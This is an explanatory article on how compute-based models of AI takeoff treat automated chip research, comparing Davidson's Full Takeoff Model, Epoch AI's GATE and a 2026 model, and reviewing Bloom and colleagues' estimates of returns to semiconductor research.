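# Automated chip research in compute-based models of AI takeoff

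## What is automated chip research, and why do takeoff models include it?

Automated chip research is the use of AI systems to do the research and design work behind better computer chips. AI systems run on chips, so when AI helps improve them, the same money can run more AI. The extra AI can do more chip research, which brings the next improvement sooner than it would otherwise arrive. Forecasters include this loop in models of AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of the world's cognitive work to doing all of it, to find out whether the loop would give AI progress a single push or keep speeding it up.

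Chip research, which forecasters often call hardware R&D, is work that yields better chips for the same spending. It includes work on chip design, manufacturing processes, and the equipment and design software used for both. Much of it happens inside a few firms. Nvidia designs processors for training and running large AI models. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures such processors and develops the methods for making them, using machines from the Dutch firm ASML that print circuits onto silicon. Chip research includes rearranging a processor's circuits so that it performs more operations per second, or working on ASML's next printing machine, but not pouring concrete for a new chip factory, or fab.

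### Three feedback loops

AI could speed up its own progress in several ways. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, divides these into three feedback loops according to what the AI improves.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | What increases | Main delay in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI developers on algorithms, training data and ways of using trained models | What each chip achieves | Training a new model (about three months) |
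| Chip research | Research and design at Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and similar firms | The quality of each chip | Fitting new technology into fabs and printing chips (many months) |
| Chip production | Mining, construction and factory work, with robots | The number of chips | Building new fabs (years) |

Forethought expects AI to take over the work in the order shown in the table. Software research comes first because it happens on computers and AI developers can generate the training data from their own workflows. Chip engineers work at other firms, do a wider variety of tasks and learn much of their trade from senior colleagues, so data on how they work is harder to get. Their experiments are also physical, which makes it harder to check automatically whether an AI has done a task well. Chip production comes last because it needs advanced robots.

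The division into loops is partly a matter of convention, and Forethought calls its choice of three "somewhat arbitrary". A fab can often start making a new processor design immediately, whereas ASML's research can improve production only after the new machine has been built and installed. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists these as two loops, one for better designs on current manufacturing processes and one for new tools and processes. Forethought's definition of chip research covers only the cognitive work. Laboratories and test equipment are a separate input, and a model that ignores them will overstate the loop's strength.

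Research also differs from production economically. A better design can improve every chip a fab makes from then on, while a second fab adds only its own output. A chip research feedback loop can therefore run without new fabs or robots to build them.

### Effective compute

To compare better chips with better software or a bigger budget, a model needs a common unit. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, multiplied three quantities to get one:

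effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. FLOP per dollar measures hardware quality, written H, as the amount of computation a dollar of chips buys. The software term measures how well AI algorithms use that computation. If software doubles, each operation does the work that two did before. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains how researchers measure software improvement. They estimate how many times more training computation the old software would have needed to reach the same capability, then multiply the actual computation by that factor.

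Suppose a developer spends $100 million on a training run at 10^18 FLOP per dollar. The run uses 10^26 FLOP. Some years later, the developer has software that is ten times as efficient and chips that give twice as many FLOP per dollar, and spends $500 million. The new run uses 10^27 physical FLOP, which is equivalent to 10^28 FLOP with the old software. Effective compute has grown by a factor of 100, or two orders of magnitude (OOMs). Software contributed 1 OOM, higher spending 0.7 and better chips 0.3.

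Chip research raises the middle term, FLOP per dollar. Because the three terms multiply, doubling FLOP per dollar has the same effect as doubling the budget, and the growth rates of the terms add up to the growth rate of their product. The software term has lately been growing very fast. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less training computation each year to reach the same capability.

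The multiplication is a simplification. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out that some software improvements work well only at scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. More computation may therefore have made possible some of the progress that forecasters credit to software.

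### What makes a model compute-based

In a compute-based model, AI's abilities depend on effective compute. Davidson assumed that some amount of computation would have been enough to train AI to perform all cognitive tasks with 2020 algorithms, and that later software only reduces that amount. Davidson's best guess in 2023 was that AI could perform every cognitive task at 10^36 effective FLOP and a fifth of them, weighted by economic value, at 10^32. The length of takeoff is then roughly the four orders of magnitude (OOMs) between those levels divided by the rate at which software, chips and spending together add OOMs.

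Other forecasts have the same structure. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* combines investment with hardware price-performance to get physical FLOP, then adjusts for algorithmic progress to get effective FLOP. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of task an AI can complete as a function of training compute times an algorithmic multiplier.

Davidson's framework does not model training data separately, leaves out the discovery of entirely new approaches to AI, and ignores the lag between developing an AI system and deploying it. Its advantage is that people can measure its inputs, and chips are among the easiest to measure.

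The earlier "biological anchors" forecast, on which Davidson built, treated chip progress as a background trend. It extrapolated past improvement in FLOP per dollar, with a doubling every two and a half years. That is reasonable while human researchers do the work and their numbers grow steadily. Once AI can do chip research, however, the trend depends on how much AI there is, which in turn depends on the chips. Davidson therefore made FLOP per dollar respond to research effort and let AI supply a growing part of that effort.

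Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because developers can use better software in research almost immediately, whereas better hardware typically takes years of manufacturing and construction. They add that AI-driven hardware improvements would make a sharp acceleration more likely. Forethought puts more weight on chips because the software loop may be too weak to keep AI progress accelerating by itself, while software and chip research together might be enough.

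### How research effort becomes progress

To represent any of these loops, a model needs a rule that turns research effort into better technology. Most use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, the idea production function:

dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, which for chip research means FLOP per dollar, and the left-hand side is how fast A rises. E is the research input. Chan and colleagues count only research labor, human or artificial, while *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses the computation that goes into experiments. Full versions of the equation also include a constant for each researcher's productivity, which changes the speed of everything equally.

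The exponent λ (lambda) is the parallelization penalty. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that two teams may duplicate each other's work, and that two copies of a blueprint are worth no more than one. This matters a lot for automation, which would increase the number of researchers far more suddenly than universities could.

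The exponent β (beta) stands for diminishing returns. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides of the equation by A, which gives the proportional growth rate:

growth rate of A = E^λ × A^(−β)

Each doubling of the technology halves the growth rate that a fixed research staff can achieve if β is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if β is 2. Researchers pick the easy ideas first, so the staff has to grow just to keep progress steady.

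How much does it have to grow? When A doubles, the last term falls by a factor of 2^β. To compensate, E^λ must rise by the same factor, so E itself must rise by 2^(β/λ). In other words, each doubling of the technology calls for β/λ doublings of research input if growth is to hold steady. Turned upside down, this is the returns to research:

r = λ/β

The parameter r is the number of times the technology doubles when research input doubles. Its value depends on what counts as input. Chan and colleagues warn that r is lower for labor alone than for labor, equipment and computation together, so a figure based on total research budgets overstates what additional AI researchers could achieve by themselves.

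### When a loop accelerates

So far the research input has come from outside the equation. Suppose instead that AI does all the research in a field, and that each doubling of the technology doubles the number of AI researchers the field can run. This doubling holds for chips if software and spending stay fixed, because twice the FLOP per dollar then runs twice as many AI systems. Ord makes the equivalent substitution for software by setting AI labor equal to computation times efficiency, and notes that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff did the same for chips in 1985.

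Each doubling of the technology now also doubles research input. Progress speeds up if this is more input than steady growth requires. With r = 2, steady growth requires half a doubling, or 41% more input. The loop provides 100% more, so the next doubling comes sooner. With r = 0.5, steady growth requires two doublings, or four times the input, but the loop provides only twice the input, so the next doubling takes longer. At r = 1, the loop provides the amount that steady growth requires, and growth is exponential.

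As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year. If β is 0.5, r is 2 and the next three doublings take about 0.71, 0.5 and 0.35 years. If β is 2, r is 0.5 and the next three take two, four and eight years, so the first ten doublings take more than a thousand years in total. The technology in this slower case keeps improving by the same absolute amount every year, but that amount is a shrinking percentage of the technology's current level.

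In the fast case, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into about 3.4 years. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to literally happen. The claim is that a hyperbola may fit a period of real progress better than an exponential, before physical or practical limits bring r below 1.

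Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives human population as a historical example of accelerating growth. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took about 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people grew more food and found better ways to farm, which supported still more people.

The algebra leads to the same threshold. Putting E proportional to A into the production function gives

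dA/dt ∝ A^(1+λ−β)

and growth outpaces an exponential when the exponent is above 1, which means when λ exceeds β. Ord uses the letter r for this whole exponent, so Ord's figures are not interchangeable with values of λ/β, though both measures cross 1 at the same point. In the example with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, λ/β is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.5.

The ratio r determines whether a loop accelerates, but how sharply it does so depends on the difference between λ and β. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. For AI software, Chan and colleagues average estimates from three fields of AI research to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last, and the pace of progress rises tenfold in roughly a year and a half. Their λ is oddly high, since economists usually assume it cannot exceed 1, and the estimates behind it have wide margins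 of error.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, use the same equation for software and name two simplifications. Treating research as pure thinking, with no need for computation to run experiments, makes the result too optimistic, while holding the stock of computation fixed makes it too pessimistic. Adding chip research removes some of that pessimism, because computation then grows as a result of the research. It does not resolve another difficulty, which has no remedy yet. As Chan and colleagues observe, economists have checked these equations against fields that grew by a few percent a year, and an automated research loop would take the equations far outside that range.

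For chips, the first questions are how large r is and whether it would stay above 1 as the technology matures. In 2023, Davidson estimated from historical data that r was about 5 when counting all research spending. It is also unclear how much the feedback loop would weaken if some of the research still needed people or laboratories, and how long a better design would take to become a working chip that can run more AI.

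## How do takeoff models represent chip research?

A takeoff model that includes chip research has to specify what goes into the research, how much of it AI can do, and how better chips lead to more computation. Three models, published in 2023, 2025 and 2026, do this in detail. All use a version of the idea production function, in which research effort improves chips and each improvement makes the next one harder. They differ in whether AI works directly on chip research and in how quickly better chips add to the world's stock of computation.

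### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) simulates the world economy step by step. Epoch AI wrote the code and described the model's structure in *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*. The model has separate production functions for goods and services, hardware research and software research. A production function is an equation that relates a sector's output to its inputs. All three have the same inputs: capital, human labour, effective compute, the level of automation, and total factor productivity, which measures how efficiently the sector uses the other inputs. Labour and productivity follow paths set outside the model. The outputs at each step determine how much capital, computation and automation the economy has at the next.

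In chip research, the labour is engineers and scientists, the capital includes laboratories and test equipment, and the effective compute runs AI systems that do research tasks. The production functions have a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), which limits how far one input can replace another. With two equally weighted inputs X and Z, a CES function looks like this:

output = (½X^ρ + ½Z^ρ)^(1/ρ)

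The elasticity of substitution, θ, equals 1/(1−ρ), so if ρ is −0.5, θ is about 0.67. If both inputs start at 1 and X then grows without limit while Z stays fixed, output approaches a limit of 4. The full *Takeoff speeds report* gives a similar limit for the whole economy, where unlimited cognitive labour would raise GDP only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stayed fixed. A shortage of laboratories can limit chip research in the same way. A reviewer points out in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that Davidson also models a possible shortage of robots this way, by giving capital a larger share in production.

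In the model, the share of tasks AI can take over depends on the effective compute used in the largest training run. The model interpolates between Davidson's estimates of the training compute needed to automate 20% and 100% of cognitive tasks, as Davidson explains in the forum post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. Davidson also assumed that hardware and software research tasks are somewhat easier to automate than other tasks, so AI does much of the chip research before it does much of the world's other work.

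In the model, a task is automated only when AI can perform it and there is enough computation to run the AI needed to replace everyone who does it. Better chips therefore help chip research in two ways. They make larger training runs affordable, which adds to the tasks AI can perform, and they let the same budget run more copies of existing AI.

The output of the hardware research sector is then the research input in the idea production function, where the technology that improves is hardware quality, H.

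Davidson estimated the returns to research from 2006–2022 data on graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation). Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which reuses the estimate, reports a central value of about 5.2 and a range of 4.3 to 7.1. With a value of 5.2, FLOP per dollar grows by about 26% a year if research input grows by 5% a year. Davidson also estimated a ceiling on H from the energy that computation requires.

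Better chips then increase effective compute, since the formula multiplies spending by H. Spending starts to climb faster when investors "wake up" to the economic potential of AI, and a growing economy gives them more to invest. If AI were adding trillions of dollars to the economy, demand for chips could push their price back up. Davidson did not analyse how large that effect would be, but it would depend on how quickly chip makers could expand production.

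### What the 2023 model predicted

Davidson measured takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could automate all of them. He built up the estimate in stages, starting with a rough calculation that assumed no help from AI. Effective compute in the largest training run grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year at first, because developers can devote a rising fraction of the world's AI chips to a single run. When that fraction cannot rise further, growth falls to about 0.4 OOMs a year. At an average of 0.5 OOMs a year, crossing a gap of 4 OOMs takes eight years.

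The full model includes bottlenecks that the rough calculation leaves out. Without AI automation, it gives a takeoff of about 12 years. Adding automation shortens this to about five years, raising the average speed from 0.33 to 0.8 OOMs a year. This comparison adds the effects of AI on chip research, software research and the rest of the economy together, so the seven years saved can't be attributed to chip research alone.

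Davidson's next step was a Monte Carlo analysis, which repeats the simulation many times with parameter values drawn at random from plausible ranges. Epoch AI ran it with 10,000 draws, according to its paper *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. The median takeoff was about three years. This is shorter than the best-guess case partly because the typical gap in the draws is 3.3 orders of magnitude instead of 4, and partly because some draws make hardware and software research much easier to automate than other work. Davidson also published personal probabilities, using rough judgment to adjust for factors the model leaves out.

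| Length of takeoff, in years | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations, general economy | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Simulations, hardware and software research | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.6 |
| Davidson's own view, general economy | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |
| Davidson's own view, hardware and software research | 1 | 5 | 25 |

Takeoff lasts longer in research because it tends to start earlier. In many draws, AI can already do most hardware and software research tasks by the time it can do 20% of tasks in the general economy. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a somewhat longer median takeoff for the general economy than Davidson's summary does, at 3.6 years. Its median date for AI that could automate all cognitive work is 2045, compared with 2043 in the summary. Both differences are small relative to the spread of the results.

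Davidson traced the takeoffs of less than a year mostly to a small gap combined with plenty of room to move existing chips into the largest training run, and to the possibility that AI already does a lot of AI research when takeoff begins. Neither cause requires unusually high returns to chip research. Epoch AI describes its analysis of which parameters matter most as "superficial", and the reviewer of the report objected to its method, which changes one parameter while leaving the others at their default values. This is a particular problem for chip research because high returns make little difference if people still do nearly all of the work, but a large difference if AI does. A test at one level of automation is therefore a poor guide to the effect at another. The reviewer asked for results averaged over the other parameters and for tests that vary parameters in pairs.

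These forecasts were made in 2023, and their dates now look late. Davidson assumed that AI software efficiency doubled about once a year, a gain of 0.3 OOMs. Epoch AI more recently estimated a sixfold gain each year, or 0.78 OOMs, which is faster than the rough calculation assumed for software, chips and spending combined. At that rate, software alone would cross a gap of 4 OOMs in about five years. The model's inputs are more outdated than its structure, and a user can replace the old growth rates without changing the equations.

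Davidson already expected in 2023 that software would drive the stage after takeoff. Davidson's best guess was that AI would take less than a year to go from matching human professionals at nearly all cognitive tasks to far surpassing them, mainly because the work going into software research would rise more than tenfold.

The same reviewer made two further criticisms that affect chips. The first quantifies Chan and colleagues' point that hardware and software gains do not simply multiply. Using 2021 measurements of the transformer and an older network design, the LSTM, at different amounts of training computation, the reviewer calculated that doubling a transformer's computation is equivalent to multiplying an LSTM's by 2^1.18, or about 2.3. Over the 12 OOMs between the training runs of the time and Davidson's estimate for full automation, simple multiplication would understate the gain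 from that one change of design by a factor of about 150. If later software has the same property, the model underestimates the value of better chips. The reviewer considered this comparison the strongest evidence and cited other studies that point the same way, though all of them stop far short of the 10^36 FLOP to which the calculation extends.

The reviewer also criticized the model for leaving out the time it takes to put AI to work. Growth can be hyperbolic only if the delay between an advance and its use shrinks towards zero. With a fixed delay, progress can still be fast, but the doubling times cannot keep falling indefinitely. Davidson's summary lists the missing delays among the model's limitations, and they are one reason for the adjustment by eye. That adjustment leaves the median in the table almost unchanged and raises the 90th percentile for the general economy from 12.5 years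 to 20.

### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE*, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, places a similar account of AI development inside a standard model of economic growth. Each year an imaginary planner divides world output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, chip research and software research to maximise the discounted value of consumption over the long run. Spending on chip research therefore depends on its returns compared with those of the other uses. By default, the planner knows in advance how much work AI will automate at each level of computation. Users can make the planner underestimate the returns to chip and software research by a chosen factor, to reflect that private firms capture only part of the benefit of their research.

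The equation for chips is close to Davidson's, but the research input is a sum of money, R:

growth rate of H = constant × R^λ × H^(−β) × ceiling factor

The paper uses φ for the exponent β. Epoch AI estimated R at roughly $100 billion a year. It started from the 2022 research budgets of large hardware firms, including $17.5 billion at Intel, $5.5 billion at TSMC and $5.3 billion at Nvidia, then assumed that about 100 firms do significant hardware research, with budgets that fall steeply from Intel's. H starts at 10^18 FLOP a year per dollar of hardware, based on Nvidia's H100 processor, and initially grows by 27.5% a year.

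Under the default exponents, chip progress responds weakly to spending. Epoch AI took a λ of 0.4 for human researchers from a study of the chess program Stockfish, then multiplied it by 0.35 to get 0.14, because research labour grows less than proportionally with the research budget. With this λ, doubling the budget raises the growth of H only from 27.5% to about 30% a year. For β, Epoch AI divided the original 0.4 by Davidson's returns of 5.2, which gives 0.077. The ratio of the exponents in the model is therefore 0.14/0.077, or about 1.8, rather than 5.2. Davidson's estimate already included all research spending, so the conversion from labour to money may discount the returns twice.

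The ceiling factor slows progress further. It starts at 1 and falls to 0 as H approaches its maximum, in proportion to the OOMs of improvement left. The default maximum is 10^23 FLOP a year per dollar, 5 OOMs above the starting point, so after a hundredfold improvement the factor is 0.6. By then the H^(−β) term has also fallen, to 0.7 of its original value. To keep chips improving at 27.5% a year, research spending would then have to be about 480 times its starting level, or $48 trillion a year, which is more than 40% of world output at the start of the model. Without the ceiling, the required increase would be about 12-fold.

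The height of the ceiling is thus a strong assumption, and Epoch AI allows for 2 OOMs of error in either direction. Epoch AI estimated the ceiling using Davidson's method. It multiplied the most operations a conventional chip could perform per joule by the joules a dollar might buy if electricity fell to one cent per kilowatt-hour, then spread the result over ten years of use. The calculation uses an energy limit for operations on 4-bit numbers, but the H100 figure at the starting point is for operations on 16-bit numbers, which take more energy. Epoch AI's own 16-bit limit would put the ceiling at about 10^22 and leave 4 OOMs of room instead of 5.

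AI has no direct role in chip research in *GATE*. It automates tasks in the general economy, which raises output, and the planner can spend some of the extra output on chip research. The research equation would not change even if AI could do the work of every engineer at Nvidia. Epoch AI chose money as the input to avoid tracking human and AI researchers separately, and argues that total investment becomes a more suitable measure as AI takes over research. Users can raise λ to represent more automated research, but it then stays at that value for the whole simulation, even as the AI improves.

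*GATE* also leaves out AI's effect on research outside AI software and chips. Epoch AI explains that including it would, for many parameter values, produce hyperbolic growth that the planner's optimisation cannot easily handle. As the model stands, growth speeds up while AI is automating tasks and then tends towards a steady rate. *GATE* is therefore a poor guide to whether chip research could keep AI progress accelerating, because its structure rules out some of the ways that could happen.

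The treatment of chips after the research is done is more detailed than Davidson's. The world's stock of computing capacity, Q, changes according to

dQ/dt = H × I − 0.3Q

where I is effective investment in chips and the last term removes the 30% of capacity that wears out or becomes obsolete each year. A better chip raises H and so adds to what each new dollar buys, but it does nothing for the chips already in data centres. Better software improves the whole stock at once.

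Building up the stock quickly also costs extra. Chipmakers need specialised machines and materials, and a new fab takes roughly 1.6 to 2.2 years from construction to production. The model represents this with adjustment costs, which raise the price of new chips above the basic price and increase steeply with the speed of expansion. With the default settings, adding capacity equal to 10% of the existing stock in a year costs 1.3 times the basic price, adding 50% costs 3.75 times, and adding 100% costs ten times.

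These costs also apply to better chips, which is harder to justify. They depend on how fast the stock grows in FLOP, not on how many chips the fabs produce. Suppose a year's spending would add 50% to the stock, and a new design then doubles FLOP per dollar. The fabs could in principle make the same number of chips and add 100%. In the model, the same spending adds only 68%, because faster growth in FLOP raises the costs. The rest of the benefit arrives in later years. Most chip research does not require a new fab for every improvement, so the equation probably makes the benefits of that research arrive too slowly.

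Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a review published by Epoch AI that the model improved on earlier work in showing how AI earns money that pays for more fabs. But he could not tell whether AI in the model can change how fast fabs are built, by automating construction or bypassing the existing supply chain. Judging by the equations, it cannot, because the adjustment cost parameters stay constant. Greenblatt called this and related assumptions "fatal" because they amount to ignoring AI that works faster or better than people.

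In another review on the Epoch AI site, written from an economist's point of view, the reviewer praised the rule that better chips improve only new purchases, while better software improves existing ones too. The reviewer knew of no earlier economic model with this feature and thought it critical to include. The reviewer also called the assumptions about adjustment costs controversial, though useful as a starting point for argument. The paper acknowledges that its adjustment costs may not fully capture some constraints, including chip manufacturing capacity, and proposes modelling these explicitly in future versions.

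Epoch AI describes the model's outputs as forecasts conditional on the chosen assumptions, not as its own views. It recommends the model for studying broad patterns and warns that the exact numbers are much less reliable. Greenblatt found that even the model's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his own median expectation for takeoff. Both the weak effect of spending on chip progress and the steep cost of expansion make the model's takeoff less aggressive.

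### The 2026 model

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models AI automating research itself. It describes an "innovation network" in which research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. The network includes chip research, software research and research in the wider economy.

In the notation used for the other models, hardware quality again follows an idea production function:

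dH/dt ∝ E_H^λ × H^(1−β)

Here E_H is the research input to the chip sector, including the work of AI. The computing stock grows through purchases:

new computing capacity per year = H × investment in chips

The second equation has the same form as the investment term in *GATE*. An advance in chip research doesn't increase the amount of computation until somebody buys the new chips, so the delay depends on how fast the stock of chips is turning over. Suppose H suddenly doubles, with the 30% annual loss of capacity from *GATE* but without its adjustment costs. If spending on chips only just maintains the stock, computing capacity gets halfway to its new level in about 2.3 years. If the stock was already doubling every year, the halfway point comes after about eight months, because most of the stock is recent. A boom in chip buying therefore makes chip research take effect sooner, though never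 as quickly as software research.

AI's contribution is modelled as the share of tasks it automates, which can differ between sectors. Davidson and colleagues identify two kinds of feedback from this automation. In technological feedback, better chips supply more AI labour for software research, and better software lets the same chips supply more AI labour for chip research. In economic feedback, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive when the two together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. One simulation reaches that point with only 5% of tasks automated outside software research.

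That small percentage shows why it helps to give each sector its own automated share. Suppose AI does all software research but only a few of the tasks in chip research. Those few tasks still matter, because improvements in chips carry over to the fully automated software sector. *GATE* cannot represent this case, since it has no automated share for research.

### The models compared

| | Full Takeoff Model (2023) | *GATE* | Davidson and colleagues |
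|---|---|---|---|
| Input to chip research | Capital, human labour and effective compute, with limited substitution | Money | Research effort by people and AI |
| How AI enters chip research | Takes over tasks as training runs grow | Only by raising output, which can pay for more research | Takes over a share of tasks specific to the sector |
| How better chips add computation | H multiplies spending on computation | H multiplies new investment, less adjustment costs | H multiplies new investment |
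| What determines spending | Growth of the economy and investors waking up to AI | A planner maximising consumption | Output, part of which pays for research |

The answer to a question about chip research can depend on the model. Suppose AI learns to do half the tasks in chip design while world output stays the same. In the Full Takeoff Model, research effort rises until the remaining human tasks and the supply of laboratories limit it. In the 2026 model, it also rises, and software research speeds up once buyers have installed the better chips. In *GATE*, nothing changes, so a slow takeoff in that model is not evidence that automating chip research would have little effect.

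The models also differ in how they treat a new chip design that doubles FLOP per dollar. In the Full Takeoff Model, the same spending on a training run buys twice the computation. The 2026 model adds a delay while new chips replace or outnumber the old ones, and *GATE* adds both that delay and a penalty for expanding quickly. The two later models are more realistic on this point, because a developer cannot train AI on a new chip until it has been made and installed.

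## How much progress has chip research effort bought?

All three models need a figure for how much chips improve when research effort grows. The best-known evidence comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. The four economists asked whether a constant number of researchers can keep a technology improving by a constant percentage each year, as many theories of economic growth assume. Their leading example was Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a processor doubles about every two years. They found that keeping up this pace took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971, and they reported the same figure in the version published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. Forecasters have used this kind of evidence to argue that chip research yields unusually large improvements for the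 effort involved.

### What the economists counted

Bloom and colleagues used transistor counts as their measure of output. They assumed a steady doubling every two years instead of measuring progress year by year. This is growth of 35% a year, continuously compounded, or 41% from one year to the next. The other growth rates taken from their work below are also continuously compounded.

The measure of research input is the sum of the research budgets of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment around the world. It includes firms that have since faded, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor, because leaving them out would understate early research. For conglomerates such as IBM, Toshiba and Samsung, it includes only a fraction of the budget, based on the share of the firm's patents that concerned semiconductors.

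They then divided the total by the average income of college-educated men in the United States to get the "effective number of researchers", meaning the number the money could have hired. A budget of $1 billion at a wage of $50,000 counts as 20,000 researchers, and so does $2 billion at $100,000. This method also partly accounts for talent. If firms hire the best people first and pay later recruits less, the later recruits add less to the total.

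### From growth rates to r

When a technology and its research input both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of the technology divided by that of the input. Here the technology grew by 35% a year and research effort by 6.8%, so r is 35/6.8, or about 5. Bloom and colleagues express the same result through diminishing returns, setting λ to 1 and obtaining a β of 6.8/35, or about 0.2.

Counting doublings gives the same answer. From 1971 to 2014, transistor counts doubled about 21.5 times, a roughly three-million-fold increase, while research effort doubled a little over four times. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of transistor counts, or a 32-fold increase.

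If research input grows by 7.4% a year and r is 5, hardware quality grows by 37% a year. Research input then doubles about every nine years, and hardware quality doubles about every 1.9 years.

The 32-fold figure describes the long run. If the number of chip researchers suddenly doubled and then kept growing at 7.4% a year, progress would at first be twice as fast, assuming λ is 1. Chips would be about 1.4 times as good as they would otherwise have been after one year, and about eight times as good after ten years. The advantage would approach 32-fold only after several decades, because researchers reach the harder problems sooner when the technology advances faster.

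### Harder ideas and high returns

Bloom and colleagues measure research productivity as the percentage improvement in a technology divided by the number of effective researchers. It fell by half about every ten years in chips and every 13 years in the US economy as a whole. The difficulty of finding new ideas is therefore growing faster in chips than in the economy overall.

That comparison is over time, however, and chips improved far more in that time. By β, which compares equal amounts of progress, chips do very well. The working paper's β for the whole economy is 3.4. Davidson and colleagues use the published version's figure of 3.1, which makes r about 0.32. At these values, research effort has to rise more than eightfold to keep growth steady when the economy's productivity doubles. It rose only 14% for each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. In the same study, β for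 corn, soybeans and wheat ranges from 3.7 to 7.2, so r for those crops is below 0.3.

High returns also mean that chips would have improved a lot even if research effort had not grown. By the same equation, if the research staff had stayed at its 1971 size, transistor counts would still have grown about a thousandfold by 2014, with growth slowing from 35% a year to about 9%. The remaining factor of 3,000 came from hiring more people.

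Firms kept hiring researchers even as each one achieved less. Bloom and colleagues suggest that because chips are useful in almost every industry, demand for better ones grew fast enough to make the extra research worth paying for. The rapid growth in research then brought the field to harder problems sooner, so the steep fall in research productivity is mostly a result of how quickly the field advanced.

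There is some dispute over whether ideas are getting harder to find. Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026) quotes an abstract reporting that US firms' patents per unit of research input rose over 45 years. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as a fixed percentage improvement, and concede that a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Their definition is the useful one for a takeoff model, because a patent that leaves FLOP per dollar unchanged doesn't contribute to the feedback loop.

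### Which research counts

The calculation assumes a single growth rate for output, 35%, so r depends heavily on how fast research effort grew. Bloom and colleagues added up the research budgets in several ways, each giving a different growth rate for effort. Dividing 35% by each of these rates gives the corresponding value of r.

| Research included | Increase, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | Implied r |
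|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Every firm's budget weighted by its share of semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| The same, with conglomerates and memory-chip makers counted at half | 11-fold | 5.6% | 6.2 |
| Full budgets of specialist chip firms, with conglomerates and memory-chip makers counted at half | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel only, weighted by patents | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

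The Intel row is the outlier and can reasonably be set aside. Intel was three years old in 1971 and accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research, so its budget grew quickly from almost nothing. Its engineers were also building on what the rest of the industry had learned. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) note in *Estimating Idea Production* that when a field is young, narrow measures of input often grow much faster than broad ones, and it is rarely obvious which is right.

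Weighting by patents probably leaves out some relevant research. Semiconductors made up 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8% in 2010. Some of the other patents probably covered the layout and logic of processors, which counts as chip research if the aim is more FLOP per dollar. Omitting this work makes research effort appear to grow too slowly, which makes r too high. The rows with values near 5 are therefore more suitable for a takeoff model than the one with 7.3.

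The choice of wage matters less. The average college graduate may have become less able as more people went to college. If so, the wage of an equally able researcher rose faster than the figures show, and research effort grew by less than 18-fold. To allow for this, Bloom and colleagues add one percentage point a year to wage growth in the *Online Appendix* (2019). Research productivity then falls by 5.8% a year, and r rises to about 6. Dividing budgets by GDP per person instead of by wages gives a similar result.

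Omitting research in other fields is a more serious problem. A discovery in materials science can improve chips without appearing in any chip firm's budget. Bloom and colleagues point out that such help would raise measured research productivity, so it cannot explain why productivity fell. The omission therefore doesn't undermine their conclusion, but it does bias r upwards, because chip firms get credit for progress that outsiders made possible. If outside research supplied a quarter of the growth in effort that kept Moore's Law going, r for chip research alone would be about 3.9 instead of 5.1. If it supplied half, r would be about 2.6.

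Nobody knows the true share. Erdil and colleagues quote Bloom and colleagues' explanation for leaving out the falling price of light, an otherwise attractive case study. Electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed to the fall, and Bloom and colleagues could not assemble a research series that covered them all. They kept the cases in which they felt most confident, including chips. But chips also draw on optics, chemistry and software as well as electronics, so they differ from lighting only in degree.

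Cheaper computing is another hidden input. Chip engineers use computers to simulate circuits and check designs, and a dollar bought vastly more computation in 2014 than in 1971. Bloom and colleagues' method counts a dollar spent on a computer only as the labour it could have bought, so real research input rose by more than 18-fold. The Full Takeoff Model treats computation as a separate input to chip research, so it may count some of the benefit of cheaper computers twice, once in the past returns to research and again in the growth of computation. The size of the error depends on how much of a chip firm's research relies on computing.

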